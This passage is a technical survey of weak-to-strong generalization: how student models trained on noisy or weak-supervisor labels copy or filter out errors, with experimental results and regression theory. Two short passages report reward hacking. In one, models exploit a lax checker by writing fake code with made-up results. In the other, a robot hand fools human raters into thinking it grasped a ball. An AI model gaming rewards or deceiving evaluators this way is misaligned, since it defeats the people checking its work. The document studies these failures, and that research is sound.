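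The closest comparison on text is in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025). The student, BERT, was trained to identify which of nine relations holds between two things mentioned in a sentence, using labels that were about 50% accurate. The supervisor, Llama-3-70b, is far larger than BERT, so this is not a weak-to-strong experiment, but it also trains a student on labels that are often wrong.

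| Source of the wrong labels | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the student |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 50.0% | 65.1% |
| Injected noise that depends on the input's features | 50.0% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3-70b, without examples in its prompt | 47.5% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3-70b, with a few examples in its prompt | 48.5% | 50.5% |
| Flips to similar classes | 50.0% | 41.0% |

The student gained 15 points over its labels with uniform noise, but only 2 to 4 points with labels from Llama. The error rates don't match exactly, since Llama's label accuracy was measured on the test set and is slightly below 50%, but a difference of a few points is unlikely to explain the gap. With injected noise that depended on the input, the student still gained almost 10 points, so making errors depend on the input is not enough to make them behave like a language model's.

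Flipping labels to similar classes did more harm than Llama's real errors. When half of a class's labels are changed to the same wrong class, the right and wrong labels are equally common. Accuracy dropped at about this point in Rolnick and colleagues' image classifiers.

The same work also compares real labelers with each other. Llama-3.1-70b with examples in its prompt and Llama-3.1-405b without them both labeled 55.2% of the test set correctly. The student reached 57.7% accuracy with labels from the smaller model and 54.8% with labels from the larger one. The error rates matched by coincidence, so there is only one such pair, on one task, but the result suggests that the pattern of errors matters even when every error comes from a language model.

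Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, made a similar comparison with medical images. BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions, judged whether images of lymph-node tissue contained cancer, with an error rate of 27.2%. A small image classifier then trained on 50,000 of these labels together with 1,000 expert ones. With the expert labels alone, the classifier's chance of ranking a cancerous image above a healthy one was 0.936. Adding BiomedCLIP's labels reduced this to 0.854, while adding labels with random flips at the same rate raised it to 0.958. On chest X-rays, however, random flips did more harm than BiomedCLIP's errors.

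A model's own errors can also be worse for it than random ones. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes small models that learned to handle longer inputs by training on their own answers. They tolerated random replacement of up to 80% of the labels. But with comparable amounts of data, training time and label accuracy, they did worse with self-generated answers than with labels containing random errors. Here the supervisor and the student are the same model, so its errors should be especially easy to learn.

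*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) compares random mistakes in worked problems with mistakes that follow one consistent false rule. Both kinds of training text had the same number of corrupted steps. Models preferred the correct version of a solution to the false one in 74.5% of pairs after training with random mistakes, and in 47.2% after training with the consistent rule. Part of this gap may arise because random mistakes are spread over many rare wrong answers, whereas a consistent rule always gives the same one. The comparison does not separate this effect from the predictability of the mistakes.

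The contrast also appears in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, a checker marks them right or wrong, and training makes the approved answers more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable checkers, reports that Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems with rewards reversed for 40% of the training questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. This tolerance varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed.

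A model can average out label errors only if some labels are correct. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a mathematics model on reference answers that were all wrong. Random answers made the model less accurate than it was before training, and did more harm than wrong answers written by a language model. Both error rates were 100%, so the model had no correct majority to recover.

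*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic checker errors on long sums, using Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. Moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on final performance. The same was true when the checker rejected correct answers written in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format. Wrongly accepting answers did more damage. When the checker approved anything containing the word "python", the models began to write imitation code with made-up results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

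Egashira and colleagues could not hold the error rate equal throughout, because a model that learns to exploit a checker changes how often the checker is wrong. For example, when the checker accepted answers close to the correct number, its rate of false approvals rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. The initial error rate did not predict the outcome well. A checker that accepted near misses unevenly above and below the correct number caused a collapse, while a version that accepted them evenly made more errors at the start but only stopped the model from improving further.

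## How far students copy a weak model's mistakes

An experiment with injected noise can reveal more about a real weak model's errors the closer those errors are to random flips. In their main experiments, on language tasks, chess puzzles and chatbot preferences, Burns and colleagues looked for copying by comparing each student's answers with its supervisor's. The students repeated many of their supervisors' errors, but it is harder to tell how many of those errors they learned from the labels.

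### Agreement on right and wrong labels

Agreement combines the supervisor's right answers that the student keeps with the wrong answers that it repeats. Let w be the supervisor's accuracy, a the share of its right answers that the student also gives, and b the share of its wrong answers that the student also gives. With two classes,

agreement = w·a + (1 − w)·b

student accuracy = w·a + (1 − w)·(1 − b)

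The second formula holds because a student that rejects a wrong answer has only the right one left. For a mid-sized student on language tasks, the charts of Burns and colleagues give roughly w = 0.6, a = 0.9 and b = 0.7. With these values, agreement is 82% and the student's accuracy is 66%.

After plain training, the student's agreement with its supervisor was high on all three kinds of task and at every model size, and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. When agreement exceeds accuracy, the student repeats the supervisor's wrong answers on more inputs than it departs from its right ones. In the example, those shares are 28% and 6% of inputs.

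### Overfitting in a single pass

Burns and colleagues found that students could overfit to a supervisor before seeing any example twice. Overfitting usually means memorizing particular training examples, often after seeing them many times. On the chatbot preference task, they trained for one pass through the data. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then fell well before the pass ended. Accuracy typically kept rising when the two were closer in size.

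The student cannot have memorized the test examples, so the decline suggests that it was learning how the supervisor tends to answer. Because each step of a single pass brings new weak labels, the decline resembles Zeinalpour and Najafi's result, in which a linear student outperforms its supervisor only up to a certain number of labels.

To measure how much copying the weak model's mistakes hurts the student, Burns and colleagues tested the student against true labels throughout training and picked the point where it was most accurate. On language tasks, PGR at that point was 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training, and 10 points higher than when the student best matched held-out weak labels. On the preference task, the gain over the end of training was about 5 points. These gains may be slightly too large, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate.

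Weak labels are a poor guide to when to stop training because a student matches them better both when it learns the task and when it learns the supervisor's errors. Stopping based on true labels avoids this problem, but it can't be used where nobody has true labels. The 15 points also leave out some copying. A student may pick up errors early in training, while its accuracy is still rising because it is learning the task faster than the errors.

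The confidence loss, which encourages a student to trust its own answers, reduces this overfitting. It rounds those answers to 0 or 1 using a cut-off that moves so that half of each batch counts as positive, which assumes that the classes are equally common. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, stopping at the best true accuracy raised PGR on language tasks by only about 5 points with this loss, compared with 15 points under plain training. Students also agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they repeated fewer wrong answers. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy. By the formulas above, this happens when b is less than one half, so these students rejected most of the wrong answers they had been trained on. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with plain training.

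### Larger students repeat fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisor, even though they can represent more complicated patterns and might be expected to imitate it better. The trend was especially strong on inputs where the supervisor was wrong. It also appeared when they measured how much probability the student gave to the supervisor's answers, and agreement fell with student size on chess puzzles and chatbot preferences as well. They call this inverse scaling because larger models are worse at matching the weak labels, which is what they are trained to do.

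Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may have difficulty fitting the errors of a smaller one, at least with limited data. Earlier work on distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's predictions, found similar difficulties even when the learner had enough capacity. This could also explain why standard ways of restraining a model during training, such as penalizing large weights or adjusting only a small part of each layer, did not significantly improve results. Burns and colleagues note that such restraints could matter more if the student were better at fitting the weak labels.

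Even when a student repeats its supervisor's errors, its internal features may still contain the right answer. Burns and colleagues tested this on some of the language tasks by training a linear classifier on the student's final features, using true labels. The classifier was 72% accurate on the original model's features and 78% accurate after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels. The latter result was noticeably better than the fine-tuned student's own answers. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels made the true answer easier to read from the features, even though the student still repeated many of the supervisor's errors.

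### The dispute over human errors

A long-standing worry in AI safety is that human raters make regular errors that a short description could capture, so a model that learns to predict their ratings perfectly will also learn to predict those errors. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand trained on human judgments learned to hover between the camera and a ball, so that it looked to people as if it were grasping the ball. Researchers disagree about whether experiments with noisy labels and weak supervisors make this worry less serious.

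Those who think students can avoid copying a weak model's regular mistakes cite two results. The image classifiers of Rolnick and colleagues stayed accurate when most labels were wrong, even when the wrong labels tended to be digits easily confused with the right ones. Larger students also kept improving on labels from the same weak supervisor. Neither result would be expected if models readily learned every regular error in their labels.

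Their opponents answer that the correct digit was still the most common label in the noise experiments, and that accuracy dropped sharply when a wrong digit became as common. With human raters, the worry is about inputs where most raters would make the same mistake, so that the wrong label is the most common one.

The first group replies that labeling many, but not most, images of a 1 as a 7 is also a regular error. If networks learned such errors, accuracy should fall steadily as the errors become more frequent, but it hardly fell until the two labels were almost equally common. But the experiment scored only a network's top answer. If 20% of the 1s are labeled 7, a network can learn that error perfectly and still have perfect accuracy, because its top answer is 1. The noise experiments are therefore weak evidence against the worry.

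The weak-to-strong results are more relevant because a weak model gives only one label for each input, even when that label is wrong. The rough values above put the student's error at 34%, and the opponents estimate that copying accounts for the 28 percentage points that repeat the weak model's errors. That would make copying the main obstacle to higher accuracy.

This estimate assumes that the student would otherwise have answered all those questions correctly. But some questions are hard for both models, and two models with similar training may make the same mistake independently. For example, a student the same size as its supervisor, if trained on true labels, would essentially be another copy of the supervisor, with much the same errors, despite never being trained on the supervisor's answers.

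To separate copied errors from those the student would make anyway, we need to know how often the same student makes the supervisor's errors after training on true labels. The agreement charts of Burns and colleagues don't include this baseline, but the strong ceiling gives a rough limit. Suppose the ceiling is 82%, the average they report for fine-tuning on true labels on some of their language tasks. The student trained on true labels is then wrong on 18% of inputs. If all these errors coincide with the supervisor's, they account for 18 of the 28 points, and the other 10 are due to the weak labels. If they are independent of the supervisor's, they account for about 7 points, leaving about 21. Copying would then cause between 10 and 21 of the 34 points of error. These figures come from different sets of tasks, so the calculation is only an illustration.

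Inverse scaling, in which larger students end up with fewer of the supervisor's errors, should be compared with the same baseline. A larger model makes fewer errors of its own, so it will repeat fewer of the supervisor's wrong answers even if its tendency to copy hasn't changed. The trend therefore doesn't show that larger students are worse at learning those errors.

### A student trained on true labels as the baseline

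Goel and colleagues provide such a baseline for newer models. They paired each of four weak supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three students (7 to 9 billion) and trained all 12 pairs on 15 binary language classification tasks. They also trained each strong model on true labels, using the same examples as the supervisor. They then divided the test inputs into four groups by whether the supervisor and the strong model trained on true labels were right or wrong.

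| Supervisor | Strong model trained on true labels | Approximate share of inputs | Accuracy of the student trained on weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76% | 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 72% |
| Right | Wrong | 3% | 42% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11% | 12% |

The shares are calculated from average accuracies. The supervisor was right on 79.2% of inputs, the strong model trained on true labels was right on 86.3%, and at least one of the two was right on 89.2%. The student trained on weak labels reached 82.5%, and these averages give a PGR of about 0.46.

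The supervisor is wrong on about 21% of inputs. The strong model trained on true labels repeats roughly 52% of these errors without having seen the supervisor's labels, and the student trained on the supervisor's labels repeats about 59%. By this measure, most of the errors the student repeats are shared rather than copied. The errors that weak labels add on inputs where the supervisor is wrong amount to only about 1.5% of all inputs.

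These calculations are approximate because the accuracies in the table are averaged over tasks, and group sizes differ between tasks. Weighting the accuracies by the groups' shares gives a student accuracy of about 84%, slightly above the actual 82.5%. If all the errors missing from this estimate were repeats of the supervisor's, the student would repeat about 66% of the supervisor's errors, which is still not far above the baseline.

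Two features of the experiment probably make copying look less common than it would be in the original setting of Burns and colleagues. Goel and colleagues trained their students with the confidence loss, which discourages copying. Their students were also only a few times larger than their supervisors, so the models had more difficulties in common. In the original setting, a GPT-4 student and a GPT-2-level supervisor would probably share fewer errors, and copying could account for a larger proportion of them.

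The baseline also varies. When Goel and colleagues trained models on a different random half of the true labels, about 10% of predictions changed. Some of the student's errors on questions that the baseline model got right may therefore come from this variation instead of the weak labels. But a second baseline model might correct more of the inputs in the last row than the student did, and copying would then be more common than the calculation suggests. Several models trained on true labels would give a better estimate than one.

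The student also learned correct answers from the supervisor. On inputs that the strong model trained on true labels got wrong, the student was right 42% of the time when the supervisor was right and 12% of the time when the supervisor was wrong. Goel and colleagues call this complementary knowledge transfer, meaning that the student gains knowledge from the supervisor that the strong model trained on true labels lacks. Suppressing all imitation would therefore remove some correct answers along with the errors.

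Where only the supervisor was wrong, the student repeated about 44% of the errors on inputs it had trained on and 28% on new inputs. The difference suggests that the student memorized some wrong labels without learning a pattern that would let it predict the supervisor's errors on new inputs.

### Similarity before training

If the student and supervisor already make the same mistakes, the supervisor's labels have little to correct. Goel and colleagues tested whether this predicts how much the student gains. They measured similarity before weak-to-strong training, using a score that adjusts for accuracy:

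similarity = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy, and 1 means that they always agree. In the earlier example of a 60% supervisor and a 75% student, chance agreement is 55%, so agreement of 85% gives a score of 0.67 and agreement of 35% gives −0.44. The score in the experiment also accounted for the probabilities that the models gave to each answer.

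The more similar the two models were, the less the student improved over its initial accuracy (correlation −0.85). When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which is still statistically significant but accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation. Most of the original correlation therefore overlaps with the accuracy gap.

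Similarity also varied much more between tasks than between model pairs on the same task, so something else about the tasks could affect both similarity and improvement. Goel and colleagues do not claim to have shown a causal effect, which would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. They also excluded several weak supervisors after some of their students became less accurate during weak-to-strong training, so the results cover supervisors that could improve their students.

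The correlation measures errors that the models share before training, so it does not measure how readily a student learns new ones. Even if the student and supervisor make very different mistakes at first, the student could still find the supervisor's mistakes easy to imitate. A low similarity score would then make the weak labels look safer than they are.

### Finding the wrong labels

If a weak model's errors follow a pattern, it may be possible to find and remove the wrong labels before training the student. EleutherAI tried this with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. Students outperformed their supervisors on all 21 language datasets where there was room to improve. EleutherAI measured how well models ranked positive examples above negative ones, so its PGR values are not directly comparable with those based on accuracy.

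In its filtering experiments, EleutherAI trained simple classifiers to predict the weak labels from the student's internal features before fine-tuning. One classifier predicted each label by a vote among the 50 most similar examples. EleutherAI then removed about 10% of the training examples, generally those whose weak labels differed most from the classifier's predictions. Students trained on the remaining examples generally did worse than students trained on the full set.

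This kind of filter should catch random flips, but not errors that a weak model makes on a whole group of similar inputs. That could explain why the filters failed, but they may also have removed difficult, correctly labeled examples that the student needed. Running the same filters on randomly flipped labels would help distinguish these explanations.

EleutherAI also relabeled the training data with the trained student's answers and trained a fresh copy on them. Doing this twice in succession didn't consistently improve results. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average advantage was not statistically significant. Burns and colleagues also found little effect at about these model sizes, so this result is compatible with the large gains with GPT-4. The evidence for the confidence loss therefore comes mainly from pairs of weak and strong models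 with a very large gap between them.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, had more success with the supervisor's internal features. They trained a small network to predict whether a weak label was correct, using the supervisor's last-layer features at the end of its answer. They trained it on a dataset with known answers, then used it to score labels on other data.

The reported AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct label gets a higher trust score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.92 for general knowledge, 0.83 and 0.84 for two mathematics datasets, and 0.91 for chess puzzles. When labels are flipped at random, no function of the input can do better than 0.5 on new examples. Weak-model errors are therefore much more predictable than random ones, at least to someone with access to the supervisor's features and some examples of its errors.

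The scores also transferred between datasets with the same format. A network trained on one set of multiple-choice questions worked on others, but was less reliable on different formats, such as chess. The predictable pattern is therefore not limited to particular questions, but part of it depends on the kind of task.

A student doesn't see the supervisor's features, and nobody tells it which labels are wrong. EleutherAI's filters had the same limitation, since they learned from the weak labels. The trust scores show that a pattern exists, but not that a student will find it in ordinary training. To imitate the supervisor's errors on multiple-choice questions, a student must also predict which wrong answer the supervisor will give, which is harder than predicting that the answer will be wrong.

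Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students on the most trusted labels and compared them with students trained on the same number of randomly selected weak labels or true labels. In the general-knowledge results below, wrong labels did much more harm in one model family than in the other.

| Supervisor and student | Before training | Random selection of weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | True labels |
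|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

With unfiltered labels, the OLMo2 student scored 6.5 points below the student trained on true labels, while the Qwen3 student scored only 1 point below. The comparison doesn't hold the error rate constant, because the OLMo2 supervisor was 43.1% accurate and the Qwen3 supervisor was 52.6% accurate. But it suggests that results from one model family may not carry over to another.

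In chess, filtering out errors also favors easier puzzles, which could help the student by themselves. To test this, Uzunoğlu and colleagues selected puzzles at random but with the same mix of difficulty as the filtered set. For the smallest student, with 1.7 billion parameters, this raised accuracy from 22.1% to 24.8%, close to the 25.4% reached with trusted labels. For the largest, with 14 billion, it lowered accuracy from 38.1% to 35.9%, while trusted labels raised it to 44.1%. Difficulty explains much of the benefit of filtering for the smallest student but none of it for the largest.

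Some of the apparent errors were good answers. About 5% of the trusted chess labels disagreed with the official solution, but a chess engine often rated the supervisor's move higher. Replacing these labels with the official moves slightly reduced the largest student's accuracy. A student that repeats such a move would count as copying an error, even though its move may be better than the official one.

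### Imitating people and imitating small models

We could not infer how often students will copy people even from a precise measurement of how often they copy small models. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate people more easily than today's students imitate small models. If so, the trend towards less copying in larger students could reverse when the supervisor is human.

The gain almost disappeared when the prompt included the supervisor's verdict. A model that is good at predicting human judgments would not need the written verdict, because it could work out what a rater is likely to think. Training would then reward it for giving that answer even when it had the information to give a better one. The same could happen with small models as supervisors if a student's pretraining text contained much of their output.

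Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether results are similar when third graders supervise the strongest current models. The children's mistakes would be human, and researchers would still know the right answers. They could train a second copy of the student model on those answers to see how many of the children's mistakes it makes anyway, and how many more the first copy learns from the children's labels.

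## Which part of the supervisor's error the student can learn

A student can copy only the errors that it can represent. This can be made exact for regression, where a model predicts a number and its error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the truth. The supervisor's error splits into a part that the student learns and a part that training removes, and the two parts sum to the total, as in the Pythagorean theorem.

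### Inherited and filtered error

Suppose a supervisor model and a student model both predict monthly rents. Large flats rent for €300 above the average and small ones for €300 below, and nothing else affects the rent. The supervisor overestimates the effect of size. It also adds €200 if the advertisement has a photo and subtracts €200 if it doesn't. The student's input includes the size of each flat but not whether there is a photo. The four combinations of size and photo are equally common.

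| Flat | True rent | Supervisor's label | Student's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, photo | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Large, no photo | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Small, photo | −3 | −2 | −4 |
| Small, no photo | −3 | −6 | −4 |

The student has to make the same prediction for all large flats, and the prediction that best fits their labels is the average, 4. The student therefore learns the supervisor's exaggerated effect of size, while the effect of photos averages out. The supervisor's error is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5 and the student's is 1, a gain of 4. The misfit, the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels, is also 4.

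The two numbers agree for a general reason. Suppose the student predicts a weighted sum of its features. With unlimited labels, training finds the weighted sum closest to the labels, which mathematicians call a projection. The projection of a sum is the sum of the projections, so training treats the truth and the supervisor's error separately. If the student can represent the truth, the truth comes through unchanged, along with whatever part of the error the student can also represent. The rest of the error is uncorrelated with everything the student can represent, since otherwise the student could have fitted the labels better. The average squares therefore add up without a cross term:

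supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part

misfit = filtered part

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the gain equals the misfit. If the student had been able to take photos into account, it would have reproduced the supervisor's labels exactly, and the gain and the misfit would both have been zero. In this setting, a student benefits from being unable to represent some of its supervisor's error, as long as it can represent the truth.

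### Misfit as a measure of the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a more general version. Their student picks a function from a convex set, meaning that the set also contains every weighted average of any two of its members. All weighted sums of fixed features form such a set, so the theorem covers the common practice of training only the last layer of a network. If the set contains the truth and training finds the member closest to the weak labels, then

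student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

and the gain is at least as large as the misfit.

The proof is geometric. If we move a small step from the student's function towards the truth, the new function stays inside the set because the set is convex, so it cannot be closer to the weak labels than the student's function is. In the triangle formed by the student, the supervisor and the truth, the angle at the student must therefore be at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which are the misfit and the student's error.

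The gain can exceed the misfit. Suppose the rent model's predictions are limited to within 3.5 of the average. It predicts 3.5 above the average for large flats and 3.5 below for small ones, so its error is 0.25. The gain is then 4.75 and the misfit is 4.25.

Charikar and colleagues also extend the inequality to a finite number of labels and a student that can only approximate the truth, both of which add error terms. The finite-data terms shrink in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit.

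Classification networks usually fall outside the theorem, because the step that turns their scores into probabilities makes the set of possible functions non-convex. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives an inequality that does not require convexity or a student that can represent the true function. The inequality holds on average over the randomness in training both models, and it has an extra term that can cancel the student's gain over the supervisor. This term disappears when the student's predictions equal the average predictions of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. Roughly, this requires the student to average out whatever varies by chance from one supervisor to another.

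### What a test with independent noise can detect

Suppose the weak labels are the truth plus random noise that averages zero and is independent of the input. No function of the input is correlated with this noise, so all of it lies in the filtered part, whatever features the student has. With unlimited labels, the student recovers the truth, and the gain and the misfit both equal the variance of the noise, σ².

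With fewer labels, the student fits some of the noise by chance. For ordinary least squares with d features and N labels, the student's expected error on the training inputs is σ²·d/N and its expected misfit is σ²·(1 − d/N), so the expected gain still equals the expected misfit. With 20 features and 2,000 labels, the student's expected error is 1% of the noise variance.

An experiment that adds independent noise to true values would almost automatically confirm the predicted match between gain and misfit, even if students inherited every error that real supervisors make. The match fails only if the student's features cannot represent the truth, so the experiment tests those features. If the student's error is A even with unlimited true labels, the gain under noise is σ² − A but the misfit is σ² + A.

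Random flips of binary labels behave somewhat differently, because they do not average zero. With labels of +1 and −1, flipping a positive label changes it by −2 and flipping a negative one changes it by +2, so the error always points away from the truth. For uniform flips at rate e,

average noisy label = (1 − 2e) × true label

The student's predictions have the same sign as the true labels but a smaller magnitude. At a flip rate e of 40%, it predicts 0.2 for positive inputs and −0.2 for negative ones. The supervisor's labels have a squared error of 4e, or 1.6. Training removes 0.96 of this, leaving the student with an error of 4e², or 0.64, which comes from the smaller magnitude. PGR is therefore 0.6 when measured by squared error, but 1 when measured by accuracy, because every prediction has the right sign.

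Class-conditional flips also add an offset. With r1 and r0 again standing for the flip rates of positive and negative labels,

average noisy label = (1 − r1 − r0) × true label + (r0 − r1)

With the earlier rates of r1 = 0.4 and r0 = 0.1, the averages are 0.2 for positive inputs and −0.8 for negative ones. Almost any student can represent a constant offset, so it will inherit this one. A theorem about zero-mean noise does not cover such errors, even though they are random.

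### Fixed errors that behave like noise

Training can also filter out errors that the input determines completely. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a supervisor trained on noisy labels. In its example, the task is to recognize a car's brand, and the supervisor uses the car's overall design while the student uses the logo. The label noise leads the supervisor to associate some designs with the wrong brands. These mistakes are almost unrelated to logos, so they affect the student like independent label noise.

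The supervisor gives each car the same label every time, so the averaging happens across different cars with the same logo, whose designs cause the supervisor to err in different directions. Whether an error acts like noise therefore depends on which features the student uses.

Dong and colleagues calculate how much of the supervisor's error survives. The supervisor trains on n true labels with noise of variance σ², and the student then trains on N weak labels. The features of the supervisor span d_w independent directions and those of the student d_s. The overlap c counts the directions they have in common, with partly aligned directions counting as fractions. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the error due to the noise is

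supervisor: σ²·d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student: σ²·(c + (d_s/N)·(d_w − c)) / (n − d_w − 1)

In the directions it shares with the supervisor, the student learns all of the supervisor's error, and additional weak labels don't reduce it. In the supervisor's other directions, the student learns only a fraction d_s/N of the error, the same as for independent noise.

Suppose the supervisor has 100 directions and trains on 1,000 true labels, while the student has 20 directions and trains on 2,000 weak labels. The table gives errors as multiples of σ². It also simplifies the denominator to n, which makes all the errors from weak supervision about 10% too small but leaves their ratios unchanged.

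| Overlap | Supervisor's error | Error in shared directions | What remains from the other directions | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00095 | about 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.0008 | about 0.021 |

The student removes about 94% of the supervisor's error with an overlap of 5, and 79% when all 20 of its directions are shared. With unlimited weak labels, its error would still be 0.005 in the first case and 0.020 in the second. If the student trained directly on the supervisor's 1,000 true labels, its error would be about 0.02. Training on weak labels is therefore much better than training on those true labels when the overlap is 5, but no better when it is 20.

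These formulas cover only errors that come from noise in the supervisor's training labels. Dong and colleagues assume that both models could represent the truth almost perfectly, so that any remaining error, called approximation error, is small compared with the noise. Their supervisor is wrong mainly because its training labels were noisy and too few. If the supervisor's features miss something about the task, Dong and colleagues prove only that the resulting part of the student's error is at most the sum of the two models' approximation errors.

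Their simulations show that the assumption matters. With supervisor and student dimensions of 200 and 100 and a noise variance of 0.01, the student outperformed its supervisor whether the overlap was 10 or 90. When they lowered the noise variance to 0.0004, about the size of the approximation errors, the student could fail to outperform it. Burns and colleagues used small language models as supervisors, and some of these probably lacked knowledge or skills that their tasks required. Label noise is unlikely to be the main source of error for those models.

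Dong and colleagues also tested the theory on estimating people's ages from photographs, using features from several image classifiers. They found that PGR was closely related to the models' dimensions and overlap. But the models' feature lists had different lengths, so the researchers matched the lists with a random rotation before measuring the overlap. After a random rotation, the expected overlap depends only on the dimensions, not on whether the models use similar features, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of overlap.

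### Equal supervisor error, different student error

A real student usually can't represent the truth perfectly, even with unlimited true labels. Li and Cai call the error it would have in that case its floor. For a student that projects the labels onto its features,

student's error = floor + inherited part

gain = filtered part − floor

This explains their two cases with equal supervisor error. The supervisor's error of 5 has two parts, of sizes 4 and 1, and the student's error floor is 2.

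| Which part training filters out | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The part of size 4 | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 |
| The part of size 1 | 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 | −1 |

The student would outperform its supervisor in both cases if it were trained on true labels, but when trained on weak labels, it does worse than its supervisor if it inherits the larger part of the supervisor's error.

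The misfit is no longer a reliable guide to the gain either, because it now includes the part of the truth that the student cannot represent. If the supervisor were perfect, the misfit would equal the floor, and the student would be worse than its supervisor by the same amount. Li and Cai's results give the exact relationship:

gain = misfit − 2 × average of (truth × leftover)

The leftover is the weak label minus the student's prediction. If the student can represent the truth, the leftover is uncorrelated with the truth, so the last term is zero and the gain again equals the misfit.

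Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the last term changes the sign of the gain. Both worlds have the same inputs, weak labels and trained student, so the misfit is 1 in both. The gain is −1 in the first world, where the leftover is correct information that the student failed to absorb, and 3 in the second, where the leftover is the opposite of the truth and the student is better off without it. Researchers can't distinguish these worlds with any amount of unlabeled data, but they can with a sample of true labels, which lets them estimate the average of truth times leftover.

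### Early stopping as a filter

In the cases so far, the student filtered out the supervisor's errors because it lacked the features to represent them. A large language model can probably represent much of what a small one computes, which would leave few errors to filter out this way. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student can still outperform its supervisor if it stops training early.

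The models are two-layer networks. The first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the weights of the second. The supervisor has few units and trains on unlimited, noise-free true labels, so all of its error comes from its small size. The student has many more units of the same kind. It starts with its second-layer weights at zero and trains on as many of the supervisor's labels as it needs.

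The student learns some patterns in the labels much faster than others. After training for a time t, it has learned a share of each pattern equal to

1 − exp(−λt)

where λ is larger for patterns that are prominent in the student's features. Suppose the truth is a pattern with λ = 1 and the supervisor's error is a pattern with λ = 0.01. At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of the truth and 5% of the error. At t = 1,000, it has learned practically all of both.

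In the cases that Medvedev and colleagues analyze, the truth consists of patterns the student learns quickly. The supervisor has too few units to isolate these patterns, so its predictions also contain many slowly learned patterns unrelated to the truth. A student that stops training at the right moment leaves out most of these slow patterns. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves a similar bound for linear regression. A student that trains briefly inherits the supervisor's error in the leading directions but only a small fraction of its error in the others.

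The gain can be large without any random errors in the labels. Medvedev and colleagues normalize errors so that a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. In their linear networks, the student's error can be roughly the square of the supervisor's, so a supervisor with an error of 0.1 might have a student with an error of about 0.01. In simulations with a nonlinear network, the student's error scaled as the supervisor's error raised to the power of 1.85. These simulations stopped training at the best time for each supervisor, and finding that time requires true labels. When training continued to the end, the student copied its supervisor and the gain disappeared.

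### A limit that random noise does not have

Medvedev and colleagues also prove that the student cannot do much better than this. If L is the supervisor's error, the student's error is at least

(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4

which is never less than ¾·L².

| Supervisor's error | Lowest possible student error | Largest share of the error the student can remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 62% |
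| 0.9 | 0.65 | 28% |

A simpler argument gives a slightly weaker limit. If the average square of the truth is 1 and the supervisor makes the best use of its limited features, the average square of its predictions is at most 1 − L. A student that starts from zero never makes larger predictions, on average, than the labels it trains on, so its predictions are too small to come close to the truth when L is large. The same argument applies to a chain of students that each learn from the one before.

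Independent noise has no such limit. Its variance can be several times that of the truth, and the student's error still falls to zero with enough labels. The noise makes the labels vary more than the truth, whereas a weak supervisor's predictions vary less. In an experiment with independent noise, a student can therefore learn almost perfectly from very poor labels, but under the theorem's conditions it could not do so from a real supervisor whose labels were equally poor.

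The limit applies to students that start from zero, or that training pulls towards zero, including a new last layer on top of pretrained features, however good the features are. It doesn't apply to a student whose initial predictions are close to the truth. Medvedev and colleagues compare such a student to a Chinese speaker learning to pronounce Chinese colleagues' names from a teacher who doesn't speak Chinese. Fine-tuning a language model that can already do much of the task is closer to this exception.

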